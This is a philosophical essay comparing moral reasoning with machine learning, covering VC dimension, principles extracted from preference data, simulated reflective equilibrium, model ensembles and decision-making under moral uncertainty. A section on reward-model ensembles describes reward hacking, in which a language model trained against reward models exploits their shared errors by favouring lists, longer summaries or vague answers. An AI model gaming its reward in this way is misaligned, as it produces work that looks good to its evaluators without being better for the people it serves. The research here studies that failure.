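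The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this. A class of rules *shatters* a set of cases if, for every possible way of labelling them, some rule in the class fits all the labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The 65,536 rules in the example shatter all 16 cases, because some rule would have fitted whatever verdicts the judge had given, so their VC dimension is 16. R1 to R4 shatter some pairs of cases, such as the loop dilemma and the collision on the narrow footbridge, but no larger set, so their VC dimension is 2.

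Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1968 that if the VC dimension is finite, we can calculate how much data we need for a high probability that the chosen rule is nearly as accurate as the best rule in the class. If the dimension is infinite, no amount of data guarantees this for every possible source of cases.

The calculation is easy when the class is finite and the judge's verdicts follow one of its rules exactly. Suppose we draw cases at random and want a rule that is wrong about at most 5% of such cases. A rule with a higher error rate has less than a 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> chance of fitting *n* random cases. If the class contains *H* rules, the chance that any such rule fits all *n* cases is therefore less than *H* × 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. To keep that chance at or below 5%, we need 86 verdicts if the class contains only R1 to R4, and 275 if it contains all 65,536 rules. With 20 yes/no features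 and no restriction on the rules, we would need about 14 million. Limits on the class make learning feasible, and Harman and Kulkarni say that without them enumerative induction would allow every possible inference about new cases.

A philosopher who considers only a few short principles meets this condition easily. But the simplest version of the theory, which Harman and Kulkarni describe, also assumes that the data and the new cases follow the same probability distribution. The guarantee therefore has the same limit as a held-out test. It holds equally for R1, R2, R3 and R4, and does not cover the loop dilemma, which the source in the running example never supplies. Even if such cases made up 1% of the source, a principle that got them all wrong could still meet the 5% standard.

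The cases philosophers design don't satisfy the assumption either, because nobody draws them at random. Philosophers can still use them to rule out rival principles, but we can't use the theorem to work out how often the remaining principles will be right.

A limited class may also exclude the correct principle. The theorem compares the chosen rule only with the best rule in the class, which may be much worse than the best possible rule. If the correct principle depends on whether the agent creates a new threat, someone who considers only R1 to R4 will not find it, however many verdicts they have.

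A preference for simplicity is a partial solution. Vapnik's *structural risk minimization* arranges rules in a series of ever larger classes and weighs how well a rule fits the data against how far along the series it first appears. As the amount of data grows, the method's error rate approaches the lowest possible, although there is no general guarantee of how quickly. A philosopher who accepts a more complicated principle only when it fits considerably better does something similar. But this convergence result, too, is about error on further cases from the same source.

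### No test with known answers

An engineer who suspects that a model recognises cows by the grass around them can test the model on photographs of cows on a beach. The engineer already knows that they are cows, so any mistake will be obvious. Powers makes the same point about weather forecasts. We can see that a forecast of clouds was wrong if the sky is clear, but we can't check in the same way whether someone should have turned the trolley. The judge's verdict on the loop dilemma will help us choose between R1 and R2, but it comes from the same person as the other eight verdicts and may be mistaken for the same reasons.

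Powers's doubts about which verdicts to hold back, and whether we have enough good ones, apply even to an ordinary held-out test. Another problem is that philosophers usually know the held-back verdicts already and can't forget them while they work on a principle. Two people could avoid this if one collected the verdicts and gave the other only half of them. But this would test only whether the principle predicts the judge's verdicts, which might be wrong.

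Scientists sometimes compare several models and suspect overfitting in any that departs from the consensus. Powers thinks this method won't help much in ethics. Moral theories mostly agree about easy cases such as breaking promises, but they disagree about harming one person to save many, and that disagreement is what we are trying to resolve. It would be a mistake to settle it by counting the theories on each side.

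Some philosophers would say that there is no test with known answers because there are no moral truths. If they are right, premise 4 can't be used to object that we have no way to find the right principle. Powers assumes only for simplicity that there are moral truths, and doesn't think the idea of moral overfitting strictly requires them.

The argument doesn't strictly require independent moral truths. Suppose that the right answer about a case is whatever the judge would conclude after careful thought. R1 and R2 predict different conclusions about the loop dilemma, so at least one of them is wrong, and the judge can find out which by thinking carefully about the case. On this view, ethics has a test with known answers, and the analogy with machine learning is closer than it is for someone who believes in independent moral truths.

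Others think that people make moral rules, much as legislators make laws. They may welcome finding that several principles fit, because they can then choose the one that would work best. They could adopt R1, for example, because they don't want to live in a society that permits people to use each other without consent. But they couldn't defend that choice on the grounds that R1 fits the eight verdicts, because R2 fits them too.

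## What the argument predicts, and the evidence so far

The argument shows that people could fit different principles to the same verdicts, not that they often would. Perhaps nearly everyone who studied the eight verdicts would settle on R1, and nobody would propose the other 255 rules. An experiment could test this.

### Five predictions

Suppose we give one judge's verdicts to many people, or to many programs, and ask each for a principle exact enough to return a verdict on any case. We then apply the principles to two sets of further cases: familiar ones from the same source as the verdicts, and new ones. For any two principles, we can work out the share of each set on which they disagree. If the argument describes moral inquiry correctly, we should find the following:

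1. Principles that fit the verdicts equally well disagree more on new cases than on familiar ones. This is false if the two rates are about the same.
2. Accidents such as the order of the cases, their wording or the choice of proposer affect which principle emerges. This is false if principles found under different conditions disagree no more than principles found under the same conditions.
3. A principle's fit is a poor guide to whether it matches the judge's own verdicts on new cases. This is false if the better-fitting principles also match clearly more of those verdicts.
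4. More verdicts of the same kind don't reduce disagreement on new cases. This is false if disagreement keeps falling as familiar verdicts accumulate.
5. Disagreement gathers in cases where features that used to go together come apart. This is false if equally unusual cases that keep those features together produce just as much.

In the running example, R1 to R4 never disagree on familiar cases, and two of them disagree, on average, on a third of the eight new ones. A real proposer who applies a vague principle to the same case twice may give different answers, especially if the case is strange, and this would look like a disagreement between principles. Each proposer should therefore apply their principle twice, so that we know how much of the disagreement is just inconsistency.

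To show that accidents matter, we'd have to show that they affect which principles proposers find, not just that proposers find different ones. Suppose half of the proposers read about Kant beforehand and half read about the psychology of violence. If all the Kant readers find R1 and all the others find R2, principles from different groups disagree on half of the new cases, and principles from the same group never disagree. But if each group splits evenly between R1 and R2, principles disagree on a quarter of the cases on average, both within and between groups, because what proposers read has no effect on which principle they find.

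To test whether fit is a good guide, we need to compare principles that differ in fit, so we can't use R1 to R4, which fit equally well. The prediction about more verdicts applies only once there are enough verdicts to reveal any mistakes the judge has made.

A rival prediction is that moral principles conflict mostly in close calls, such as pushing one man to save two people rather than five, whether or not M and P coincide. The models of reoffending in Catalonia showed a similar pattern, giving different predictions mostly for people whose scores were close to the threshold. Separating M from P doesn't guarantee conflict either, since all four short principles permit the act when the victim consents.

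Experiments with different random seeds support several of these predictions for image classifiers and speech models. The closest evidence for principles in ordinary language comes from programs that extract such principles from people's choices.

### Extracting principles from choices

Companies that train chatbots collect large numbers of choices between two answers to the same request. Each choice records which answer someone preferred, but not why. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) describes a program that looks for the reasons. In ordinary constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, or constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. The inverse method starts with the judgments and looks for a list that would produce them.

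Let *p*<sub>o</sub> be the original choices and *p*<sub>M</sub>(*c*) the choices that a language model *M* makes when it follows the list *c*. The aim is to find the list of at most *n* principles that gives the best match:

maximise agreement(*p*<sub>o</sub>, *p*<sub>M</sub>(*c*)), where *c* has at most *n* principles

Agreement here is the share of choices that match, so it is the same as fit. The program can't try every possible list, so it takes five steps:

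1. A language model looks at one choice at a time and proposes principles that could explain it, such as preferring the more polite answer.
2. The program groups proposals with similar meanings.
3. It picks one proposal at random from each group and discards the rest.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the choices separately and records whether the principle favours the first answer, the second or neither.
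5. The program drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the choices. It ranks the others by their correct votes minus their incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

A language model then receives the finished list and tries to reproduce the choices, including held-out ones where there are enough data.

Accidents can affect the result at several points, including the random pick in the third step and the wording of the request in the first. Findeis and colleagues note that the request's wording affects whether the proposed principles are specific or general, and whether they describe what the judge should prefer or what it should avoid. This supports the prediction about accidents only for the wording of principles. It doesn't show that a judge using the finished lists would choose different answers.

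Findeis and colleagues call a constitution a "non-unique" compression of the data and cite Breiman's Rashomon effect. They also warn that a principle can match people's choices without being the reason for them. For example, some of their constitutions included a preference for verbose or redundant answers. Few people consciously want redundancy, but longer answers often contain more information, so preferring length and preferring information would lead to many of the same choices. Length and information are in the same position as P and M. To separate them, we would need pairs in which the longer answer contains less information.

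When the data do separate the possible reasons, the method works well. In one test, Findeis and colleagues generated choices from three arbitrary preferences: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. Each preference had its own ten pairs, and the method often recovered principles close to the original three. If every cat in the data had been green and every dog blue, the method could not have distinguished a preference for cats from a preference for green.

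Findeis and colleagues also tried adding data. They reversed a set of human choices so that a model couldn't score well by relying on its existing preferences. The resulting lists reproduced 66% of the held-out choices with 65 training choices, and 61% with 324. The test sets were different, so the drop may mean little, but there is no sign that more choices of the same kind helped. This is consistent with the prediction about more verdicts without really testing it. Short lists may have reached the limit of what they can express, and the experiment measured accuracy on familiar choices, not disagreement between lists on new ones.

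### Different lists with the same score

Clifford and colleagues used the same method to test how changing the language model affects the principles. They extracted one list with DeepSeek v3.1 and another with GPT-4o-mini, using choices from PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes value-laden and controversial topics. The lists scored 65.7% and 66.0% on held-out choices, but their contents were very different. Principles in the DeepSeek list favoured answers that show an understanding of the user's concern or attend to personal relationships, while those in the GPT-4o-mini list favoured answers that invite the user to say more or give practical advice about cash flow.

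Clifford and colleagues chose this pair because the scores were so close, so we can't tell how typical it is. They also compared the lists by reading them and didn't count how often the two lists led to different choices. Based on the scores alone, lists with error rates of 34.3% and 34.0% could disagree on anywhere from 0.3% to 68.3% of the choices. If the true figure were near 0.3%, the lists would be different descriptions of nearly the same rule.

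How principles are selected from a common pool also affects the list. One method keeps the principles with the best individual records, and these tend to be near-duplicates. Another adds whichever principle most improves the list's majority vote on the training choices, which gives a more varied list. With the original principles, the varied lists did better on the training choices (70.5% to 66.8%) but slightly worse on held-out ones (61.5% to 62.7%). So a better fit to the training choices didn't improve results even on familiar held-out choices. This looks like overfitting, although the held-out difference is within the margin of error. Testing the prediction about fit would require new cases as well.

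The format required of a rule can also affect which rule is found. Suppose someone writes a decision tree for combining 29 principles. If the principles vote and the majority wins, the tree needs at least 16,384 end points for the answer A alone. It can return A only after checking at least 15 principles that favour A, which leaves at most 14 unchecked, so each of these end points covers at most 2<sup>14</sup> combinations of votes. A wins in half of the 2<sup>29</sup> combinations, or 2<sup>28</sup>, and 2<sup>28</sup>/2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384. If the principles are ranked instead, and the highest one that applies decides, 59 end points are enough. Someone who insists on a short procedure will therefore tend to find a ranking, even if the judge was weighing the considerations against each other. The small trees that Clifford and colleagues fitted to their refined principles did resemble rankings,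 agreeing with a ranking on 96% of held-out choices and with a majority vote on 84%.

### What the agreement figures show

In the same study, a language model and a majority vote that used the same list agreed 73% of the time. The language model was right on 64.5% of held-out choices and the majority vote on 60.7%, so they would have agreed about 53% of the time if their mistakes had been independent. The list therefore has a large influence on the answer, but more than a quarter of the choices depend on how it is applied.

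Clifford and colleagues then refined the principles. They discarded weak proposals early, showed the language model examples where a mediocre principle succeeded and failed, and asked it for a better version. The refined principles often include exceptions, as in preferring specific details unless the user wants a short answer. Agreement between the two ways of applying the list rose to 78%. Both figures have a margin of error of about four points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

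They also had six language models apply the same individual principles. When two models both classed a principle as applicable, they favoured the same answer 72% of the time with the original principles and 73% with the refined ones. A single model that applied the original principles twice gave the same answer 81% of the time. With the original principles, then, two different models disagreed 28% of the time and a single model's two answers differed 19% of the time, so changing the model accounts for only about nine points of the disagreement.

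Even those nine points come largely from the smaller models. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another 78% to 80% of the time, nearly as often as the average model agreed with itself. Pairs that included a smaller model agreed 65% to 76% of the time. None of the six is a leading model today, and stronger models may be more consistent.

These results are weak evidence about whether rival moral principles disagree more on new cases. Most of the choices are about which chatbot answer is better, and even in PRISM people picked the answer they liked rather than judging whether an act was wrong. The held-out choices came from the same datasets as the training choices, so none of them was a new kind of case, as the loop dilemma is. Most of the agreement figures measure how much a vague principle leaves to the judgment of whoever applies it, but R1 and R2 contradict each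 other without being vague.

### A network trained on moral cases

Older work used actual moral verdicts. The particularist Jonathan Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) explored this idea with a small network that reads a case phrase by phrase and classifies the act as permissible or impermissible. In every case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases add motives or consequences, such as making money, taking revenge or saving many innocent people. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others.

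Some cases imitate an example by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself. Guarini trained the network to permit letting someone die to escape a burden others have imposed, but not killing someone for the same reason. It classified all 33 test cases of each type accordingly.

At least two descriptions of what the network had learned fit its classifications of all the cases where someone kills to escape a burden. In the first, killing counts against an act, escaping a burden counts in its favour, and killing weighs more. In the second, the combination of killing and escaping a burden counts against an act, but neither part has any force separately. To choose between these descriptions, Guarini presented the parts separately. The network classified a killing with no stated motive or consequence as impermissible, although every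 training case had included at least one. When Guarini replaced the action with a meaningless input and kept the escape from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible.

Guarini also examined the 24 numbers that represent each case inside the network. For one of the cases of killing to escape a burden, these numbers were closer to those for the permissible cases than to those for the impermissible ones, even though the network classified the act as impermissible. Guarini takes this as further evidence that the escape counted in the act's favour, but accepts that the other description remains logically possible.

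This is the same kind of ambiguity as between R1 and R2, except that Guarini could test the network as often as necessary. But one network can't show how much the verdicts of others would differ from its own. Someone could find out by training a hundred copies on the same 59 cases with different starting weights and comparing their verdicts on new combinations. This would take little computing power now.

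Guarini found that the way the cases were presented affected learning. Some networks learned nothing useful if they received a verdict only at the end of each case, but succeeded if they also received verdicts on the incomplete case after each phrase. This result is weaker than the prediction about accidents, because it shows that presentation affected whether these networks found a rule at all, while the prediction concerns which rule a learner finds.

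### Simulated reflective equilibrium

Networks like Guarini's keep the verdicts fixed, whereas a person who seeks reflective equilibrium may change them. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a computer model of that process. A simulated agent starts with a set of claims that it accepts and looks for a theory, meaning one or more principles, that implies them. The model scores each combination of claims and theory on three standards:

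- *account*: how closely the theory's implications match the claims the agent now accepts
- *systematicity*: how much the theory implies with how few principles
- *faithfulness*: how many of its original claims the agent has kept

The overall score is a weighted sum of the three. The agent chooses the theory that scores best with its current claims, then the claims that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until neither the theory nor the claims change.

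In one of their examples, the agent accepts five claims, and two rival principles, here called A and B, each account for some of them:

| Claim | At the start | Principle A | Principle B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepted | implies it | silent |
| 2 | accepted | implies it | contradicts it |
| 3 | accepted | implies it | implies it |
| 4 | accepted | contradicts it | implies it |
| 5 | accepted | silent | implies it |

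Each principle implies three of the claims, contradicts one, and neither implies nor contradicts the other, so the two principles are tied. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, the agent first adopts B together with claim 1 as an extra principle. Adopting A together with claim 5 would have scored just as well, and the program chose at random. The agent then rejects claim 2, which B contradicts. Next it drops claim 1 from its theory to simplify it, and finally it stops accepting claim 1 at all. It ends with B as its only principle. If the random choice had gone the other way, it could have ended with A.

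So runs that start from the same commitments can end with contradictory principles, and a random choice can decide which principle a run reaches. The two outcomes also disagree about claims 2 and 4, which the agent initially accepted. This complicates the prediction that people will disagree more on new cases than on familiar ones. If people revise their verdicts to suit their principles, they may come to disagree about familiar cases too, and the gap could shrink even if they arrived at their principles by chance. An experiment should therefore record the original verdicts separately from any later changes.

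The tie is also fragile, since A wins if the agent starts by rejecting claim 4 instead of accepting it. Beisbart and colleagues worked through this case and two other examples, and in each the simulation reached the single best outcome. They accept that there can be more than one best outcome and suggest using the model to measure how often that happens.

The answer is likely to depend on the details. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants over a wide range of starting points and settings. They drew no general conclusion about which variant performs best, because the results depended so heavily on choices such as the number of claims and the weights of the three standards. According to the project's summary of the paper, some variants have "tipping lines" where the model's behaviour changes fundamentally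 as the weights vary. How much someone values simplicity compared with keeping their original verdicts may therefore be another accident that affects where they end up.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, asked when a whole community would reach the same equilibrium. In their model every agent is certain to reach some equilibrium, and they placed many constraints on how agents deliberate. They still found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

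These simulations show that reflective equilibrium can lead to different principles, as critics of the method had long suspected, but not how often it does so for people. The claims in the example have no content, so a simulated agent can't find A more natural than B the way a person might find "using someone" more important than "pushing someone". If most people share such preferences, they could agree far more often than the simulated agents do.

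### The missing experiment

A direct test would draw many sets of principles from one person's moral verdicts, all fitting those verdicts equally well, and compare the sets on familiar and new cases. The verdicts should come from one person because principles drawn from different people's verdicts may differ just because the people do. That person should give only verdicts, since reasons would be additional evidence. They would also judge the new cases, and the experimenters would keep those verdicts secret until the end.

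The training cases could be everyday versions of the running example, in which M and P nearly always coincide. A hundred or more proposers, some human and some language models, would each look for a principle. The experimenters would randomize the order and wording of the cases. One version might describe a man's body stopping the trolley, and another the shove that put him on the track. Proposers would have to state how their principles combine, so that a simple program could apply them without anyone having to interpret a vague list.

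The experimenters would keep the principles whose fit was within, say, two percentage points of the best, and compare them on three sets of cases. The first would contain familiar cases, and the second would contain strange cases that have M without P or P without M. The third would contain equally strange cases in which M and P still occur together, perhaps with runaway satellites in place of trolleys. Without this third set, we couldn't tell whether separating the features caused the disagreement or whether people just find strange cases hard. To test whether fit is a good guide, the experimenters would check whether the principles that fitted less well also matched fewer of the judge's secret verdicts. Some proposers would receive ten times as many verdicts on familiar cases, and others just a few on cases that separate M from P.

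The result would depend on how the proposers divide among the principles. If they split evenly among R1 to R4, two proposers picked at random would disagree on average on 25% of the eight new cases in the running example. If nine out of ten found R1 and the rest found R2, the average would be 9%.

Low disagreement would be harder to interpret than high disagreement. Language models have been trained on text about the loop dilemma, and many philosophers have read about it, so any group of proposers may share a bias towards R1 that has nothing to do with the judge's verdicts. One way to check for this is to give the same proposers an artificial task with the same structure, such as choices in which every cat is green. If they disagree about the cats but agree about the trolleys, that agreement probably comes from moral ideas they already had. The secret verdicts could then be used to test whether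 the judge shares those ideas.

A version that used only language models as proposers would be cheap. Clifford and colleagues estimate that the roughly 350,000 language model calls for their published results cost $250.

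## Ensembles, or keeping several principles at once

An experiment like this might leave us with dozens of principles that fit one judge's verdicts equally well. We wouldn't have to choose between them. Engineers in the same position often keep several models and combine their outputs as an *ensemble*, either by averaging scores or by taking a vote. If the outputs for an input conflict, engineers can treat that as a warning or have the ensemble *abstain*, which means that it returns no answer and passes the case to a person.

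We could do all of this with R1 to R4. Whether it would help depends on why ensembles work for models.

### Shared and separate errors

Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 38.4%, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority does no better than any one of them. And if each model is right only half the time, so is the majority, even when the mistakes are independent.

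For models that give numerical scores, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula that covers the cases in between. Suppose *J* models make errors of the same typical size, and the average correlation between two models' errors is *ρ*. Averaging their scores then reduces error as much as averaging this number of independent models:

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*)

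The errors of the forecasting models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, so together the models would count as about 1.2 independent models. Adding more models with similar correlations would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent models can never exceed 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.75, a thousand models count as about 1.3 independent ones.

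Voting has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions about law. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Some of that gap may exist only because weaker models outvoted the strongest one. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so their mistakes had little chance of cancelling out. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but that doesn't help someone who doesn't know which model to believe.

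### Ensembles of reward models

The best-known study of this problem concerns *reward models*, which developers train to score a language model's answers as people would. A developer can have a language model write several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, or train it to write answers that score well. Both methods favour answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

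In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) asked whether an ensemble of reward models would prevent reward hacking. For each task and model size, they used five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds to make 25 reward models. The 25 were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. The scores of models with different pretraining seeds also diverged further as the researchers trained a language model to score highly on one of them.

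Ensembles of five did help. In one test, reward models picked summaries of online posts, and a larger reward model compared each pick with an ordinary summary. It rated the pick higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% when an ensemble's members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and 90% when they had different pretraining seeds.

All the reward models in an ensemble sometimes gave high scores to the same bad habit. A language model trained against an ensemble to give helpful answers wrote about half of them as lists. Only about 8% of answers in the human data were lists, and people preferred those no more often than they rejected them. Summaries of online posts doubled in length. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training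 had moved the language model's answers far from the human data, into a region where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

Those reward models had at most three billion parameters, and much larger ones might make fewer mistakes, but the problem of shared mistakes doesn't depend on size. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble from a single training procedure grows, a language model trained on its average score approaches one trained on the score that the procedure gives on average. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of members halves it. The language model therefore approaches one trained on the correct score if the procedure's errors cancel out on average, but if the procedure tends to overrate lists, a larger ensemble overrates them more reliably.

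Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect an error shared by every member of an ensemble by examining the scores alone. Suppose every member overrates long answers by two points. The scores would be the same if long answers really were two points better and the members rated them accurately. Disagreement between members reveals only the errors they don't share. To find shared errors, we need an outside measure of quality, but any errors in that measure would look just like errors the members share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated.

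They also show how searching makes the problem worse. If an ensemble picks the best of *K* answers, their upper bound on how much it overrates its pick grows with √(log *K*), so going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises the bound by about 73%.

### Reconciling the members, or sending cases to a person

Averaging gives a single answer, but the members still disagree. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, tried to make the members themselves agree, using labelled cases that they had kept out of training. They tested three methods:

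- *Outlier correction* looks for labels that the models, on average, confidently contradict, and changes them.
- *Local patching* checks whether a model's predictions are usually too high or too low for cases similar to a new one, and adjusts its prediction for the new case.
- *Pairwise reconciliation* finds the two models that disagree most and checks which of them does worse on the labelled cases where they disagree. It moves that model's predictions towards the labels and towards the average of all the models. If this reduces the model's error, it makes the same change to new cases where the two models disagree in the same direction.

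They applied these methods to 25 models on each of four datasets. On every dataset, pairwise reconciliation cut by at least 90% the share of predictions on which two models differed by more than five percentage points. Accuracy was slightly lower than with simple averaging on COMPAS and higher on the other three datasets. But the final predictions were only 1% to 5% closer to the outcomes of similar cases. Haghighat and colleagues point out that pairwise reconciliation doesn't directly address a bias that the models share, because it only acts where they disagree.

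Sometimes it is better to leave a disagreement unresolved and ask a person. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) scores how firmly an ensemble of models supports a decision. The score is the distance between the models' average probability and 50%, minus the average amount their predictions move when the input changes slightly. A person reviews any case whose score is too low.

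In one experiment, models judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. With a single model, about 40% of the wrong answers went unreviewed. That share fell to about 25% with three models and 15% with a hundred, and ten models were enough for most of the improvement. Banerjee and colleagues note that models can agree firmly and still be wrong, and no threshold short of reviewing everything would catch all such cases. They also assume that the reviewer is always right.

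### R1 to R4 as an ensemble

If R1 to R4 vote, they tie two to two on every unjudged case without consent. In the loop dilemma, for example, R1 and R4 forbid the act, while R2 and R3 permit it. Giving simpler principles more weight doesn't break the ties, because R1 and R2 are equally simple, as are R3 and R4, and each side of every tie has one principle from each pair.

Suppose someone adds the principle that it is wrong to use a person's injury or death without that person's consent. This restates R1, but if we count it separately, it breaks every tie in R1's favour. A paraphrase of any of the other three principles would do the same for that principle. The result of the vote therefore depends on how we count principles, and we can't work that out from the eight verdicts. In the formula above, R1 and its paraphrase have a correlation of 1, so together they count as one principle.

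The four principles agree that the act is permissible whenever the victim consents. But this agreement also depends on which principles we include. Here is a fifth rule:

- R5: the act is wrong when (M and P and not C) or exactly one of M and P.

Where M and P have the same value, the second part never applies and the first part gives the judge's verdicts, so R5 fits all eight. It condemns the act in all eight unjudged cases, with or without consent. The table gives the votes for "wrong" and then for "permissible":

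| Ensemble | Loop dilemma | Narrow footbridge | Either case with consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 to R4 | 2–2 | 2–2 | 0–4 |
| R1 to R4 and a paraphrase of R1 | 3–2 | 2–3 | 0–5 |
| R1 to R5 | 3–2 | 3–2 | 1–4 |
| All 256 rules that fit | 128–128 | 128–128 | 128–128 |

R5 is strange because it lets us push a volunteer off the footbridge but not divert a trolley towards a volunteer in the loop dilemma. We have good reason to leave it out, but that reason is a belief about consent that we already had, so the unanimous vote gives that belief no further support.

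Disagreement among the principles is more useful than their vote. R1 to R4 split on four of the eight unjudged cases, and adding a paraphrase doesn't change which four, because a paraphrase never disagrees with the original. Adding a distinct principle, such as R5, may reveal more disagreements but can't remove any. So the verdicts leave a case open whenever principles that fit them disagree about it, but a case may also be open when the principles agree, because we may not have thought of one that disagrees.

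The newer methods need some changes before we can apply them here. Pairwise reconciliation would start with R1 and R2, which disagree most, and look for verdicts on the cases where they disagree. We have no such verdicts, so it would change nothing. If we moved all the principles to their average anyway, they would agree that the act in the loop dilemma has a 50% chance of being wrong, which doesn't help us decide what to do.

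Outlier correction has a clearer counterpart. When the judge with a grudge against the railway wrongly condemned an employee, R1 to R4 all contradicted that verdict, so the method would have reversed it. But it would also reverse a correct verdict if the four principles shared a mistake, for example if railway employees did have a special duty not to divert trolleys towards people. It would be safer to treat the conflict as a reason to reconsider the verdict.

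The score for how firmly an ensemble backs a decision can, oddly, be lower for a case that the judge has settled than for one that the judge has never considered. For the principles, the smallest possible change to a case is to reverse one of its four features. The loop dilemma with consent, which the judge has never considered, scores 3/8, since all four principles permit the act and only removing consent would change any of their answers. The footbridge dilemma, which the judge has settled, scores 0. All four principles condemn that act, but reversing M or P changes two of their answers and adding consent changes all four. Banerjee and colleagues make changes too small to affect the right answer, whereas here nearly every change could affect it. Until we know which changes are morally trivial, only the first half of the score, the distance from an even split, is useful.

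### Whether a majority of principles is evidence

Powers warned against settling moral disagreements by counting theories. The paraphrase of R1 supports the warning, since anyone can create a majority by writing more principles.

The best reply is that agreement can still be evidence if people reach it separately. Suppose three people grew up in different places, formed principles from different experiences, and are each right about 80% of new cases. If they also make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time, just as it was for the three models. It would then be unreasonable to ignore a majority just because it is a majority.

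This reply requires the people to be right more often than chance and their errors to be at least partly independent. We have no reason to think either is true of R1 to R4. They all fit the same eight verdicts, and half of the 256 rules that fit those verdicts get any given unjudged case wrong, whatever the right answer is. Philosophers may do better than rules picked at random, but they also read many of the same books and discuss the same cases. If the errors of 30 philosophers had an average correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about two independent thinkers under the formula. We can't measure the real correlation, because that would require cases where we already know the right answer. Powers is therefore right about counting principles. Counting people could in theory provide evidence, but we don't know how much.

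### Acting without choosing a principle

Someone who can't tell which principle is right may still have to act. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes someone with £20 to spend on either a restaurant meal or bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know exactly what the money would do but not whether she has a duty to donate it.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest that such a person should give each moral theory a *credence*, the probability that it is true. An option's *choiceworthiness* under a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to that theory. Where the theories allow it, she should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, found by multiplying the option's choiceworthiness under each theory by her credence in that theory and adding the results.

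Credences solve the problem of the paraphrase, because someone who gives R1 a credence of 25% doesn't become more confident in it by writing it down twice. But we can't work out what the credences should be from the eight verdicts. Each of the four principles fits all the verdicts, so the verdicts raise our credence in each by the same factor and leave the ratios between the credences unchanged. MacAskill and colleagues say little about which credences people should have, because they are asking how to act on them.

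The argument for weighing theories in this way comes from uncertainty about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses Frank Jackson's example of a doctor with three drugs for a minor skin complaint. The first will relieve the complaint but not cure it. One of the other two will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first, although she knows it isn't the best of the three. The entry adds that it is unclear how, or whether, this reasoning extends to uncertainty about morality.

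A version of the loop dilemma has a similar safe option. Suppose the agent can also pull a brake, which will stop the trolley after it has killed two of the five. Suppose too that all four principles count each death as 1 unit of harm, and that breaking a principle adds *w* units. With a credence of 25% in each principle, the figures are:

| Option | R1 and R4 | R2 and R3 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
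| Do nothing | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Divert the trolley | −1 − *w* | −1 | −1 − *w*/2 |
| Pull the brake | −2 | −2 | −2 |

R1 and R4 forbid diverting the trolley even to save five people, so *w* must be more than 4. The expected figure for diverting is then below −3, and the agent should pull the brake. The agent doesn't need to know which principle is right or exactly how large *w* is to reach this conclusion. Adding a paraphrase of R2 as a separate principle wouldn't change the answer either.

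Without a brake, the agent should divert the trolley if *w* is less than 8 and do nothing if it is more. We know from the verdicts only that *w* is above 4. Hedging works well when one option is acceptable to every principle, but without such an option it needs information that the verdicts don't provide.

Even the argument for the brake assumes that a death counts for the same amount on every principle. Multiplying or dividing all of R1's figures by 10 would not change how R1 compares the three options, but it would change the expected figures. If *w* is 5 and we scale the figures for R1 and R4 down to less than a quarter of their size, diverting beats the brake. A death seems a natural common unit in this example, but a common unit is much harder to find for theories as different as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

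MacAskill and colleagues use other methods when theories don't allow such comparisons. If the theories only rank the options, they apply a voting method called the *Borda rule*, in which each theory gives an option one point for every option it ranks lower. Here the brake gets six points, diverting gets four and doing nothing gets two. If the theories give figures that can't be compared across theories, they rescale each theory's figures to have the same spread, so that no theory dominates just because its numbers are large.

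In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue against the simpler approach of following whichever theory seems most likely to be true. That approach would require someone with 26% credence in R2 and slightly less in each of the others to divert the trolley even when there is a brake, although they think diverting is about as likely as not to be seriously wrong.

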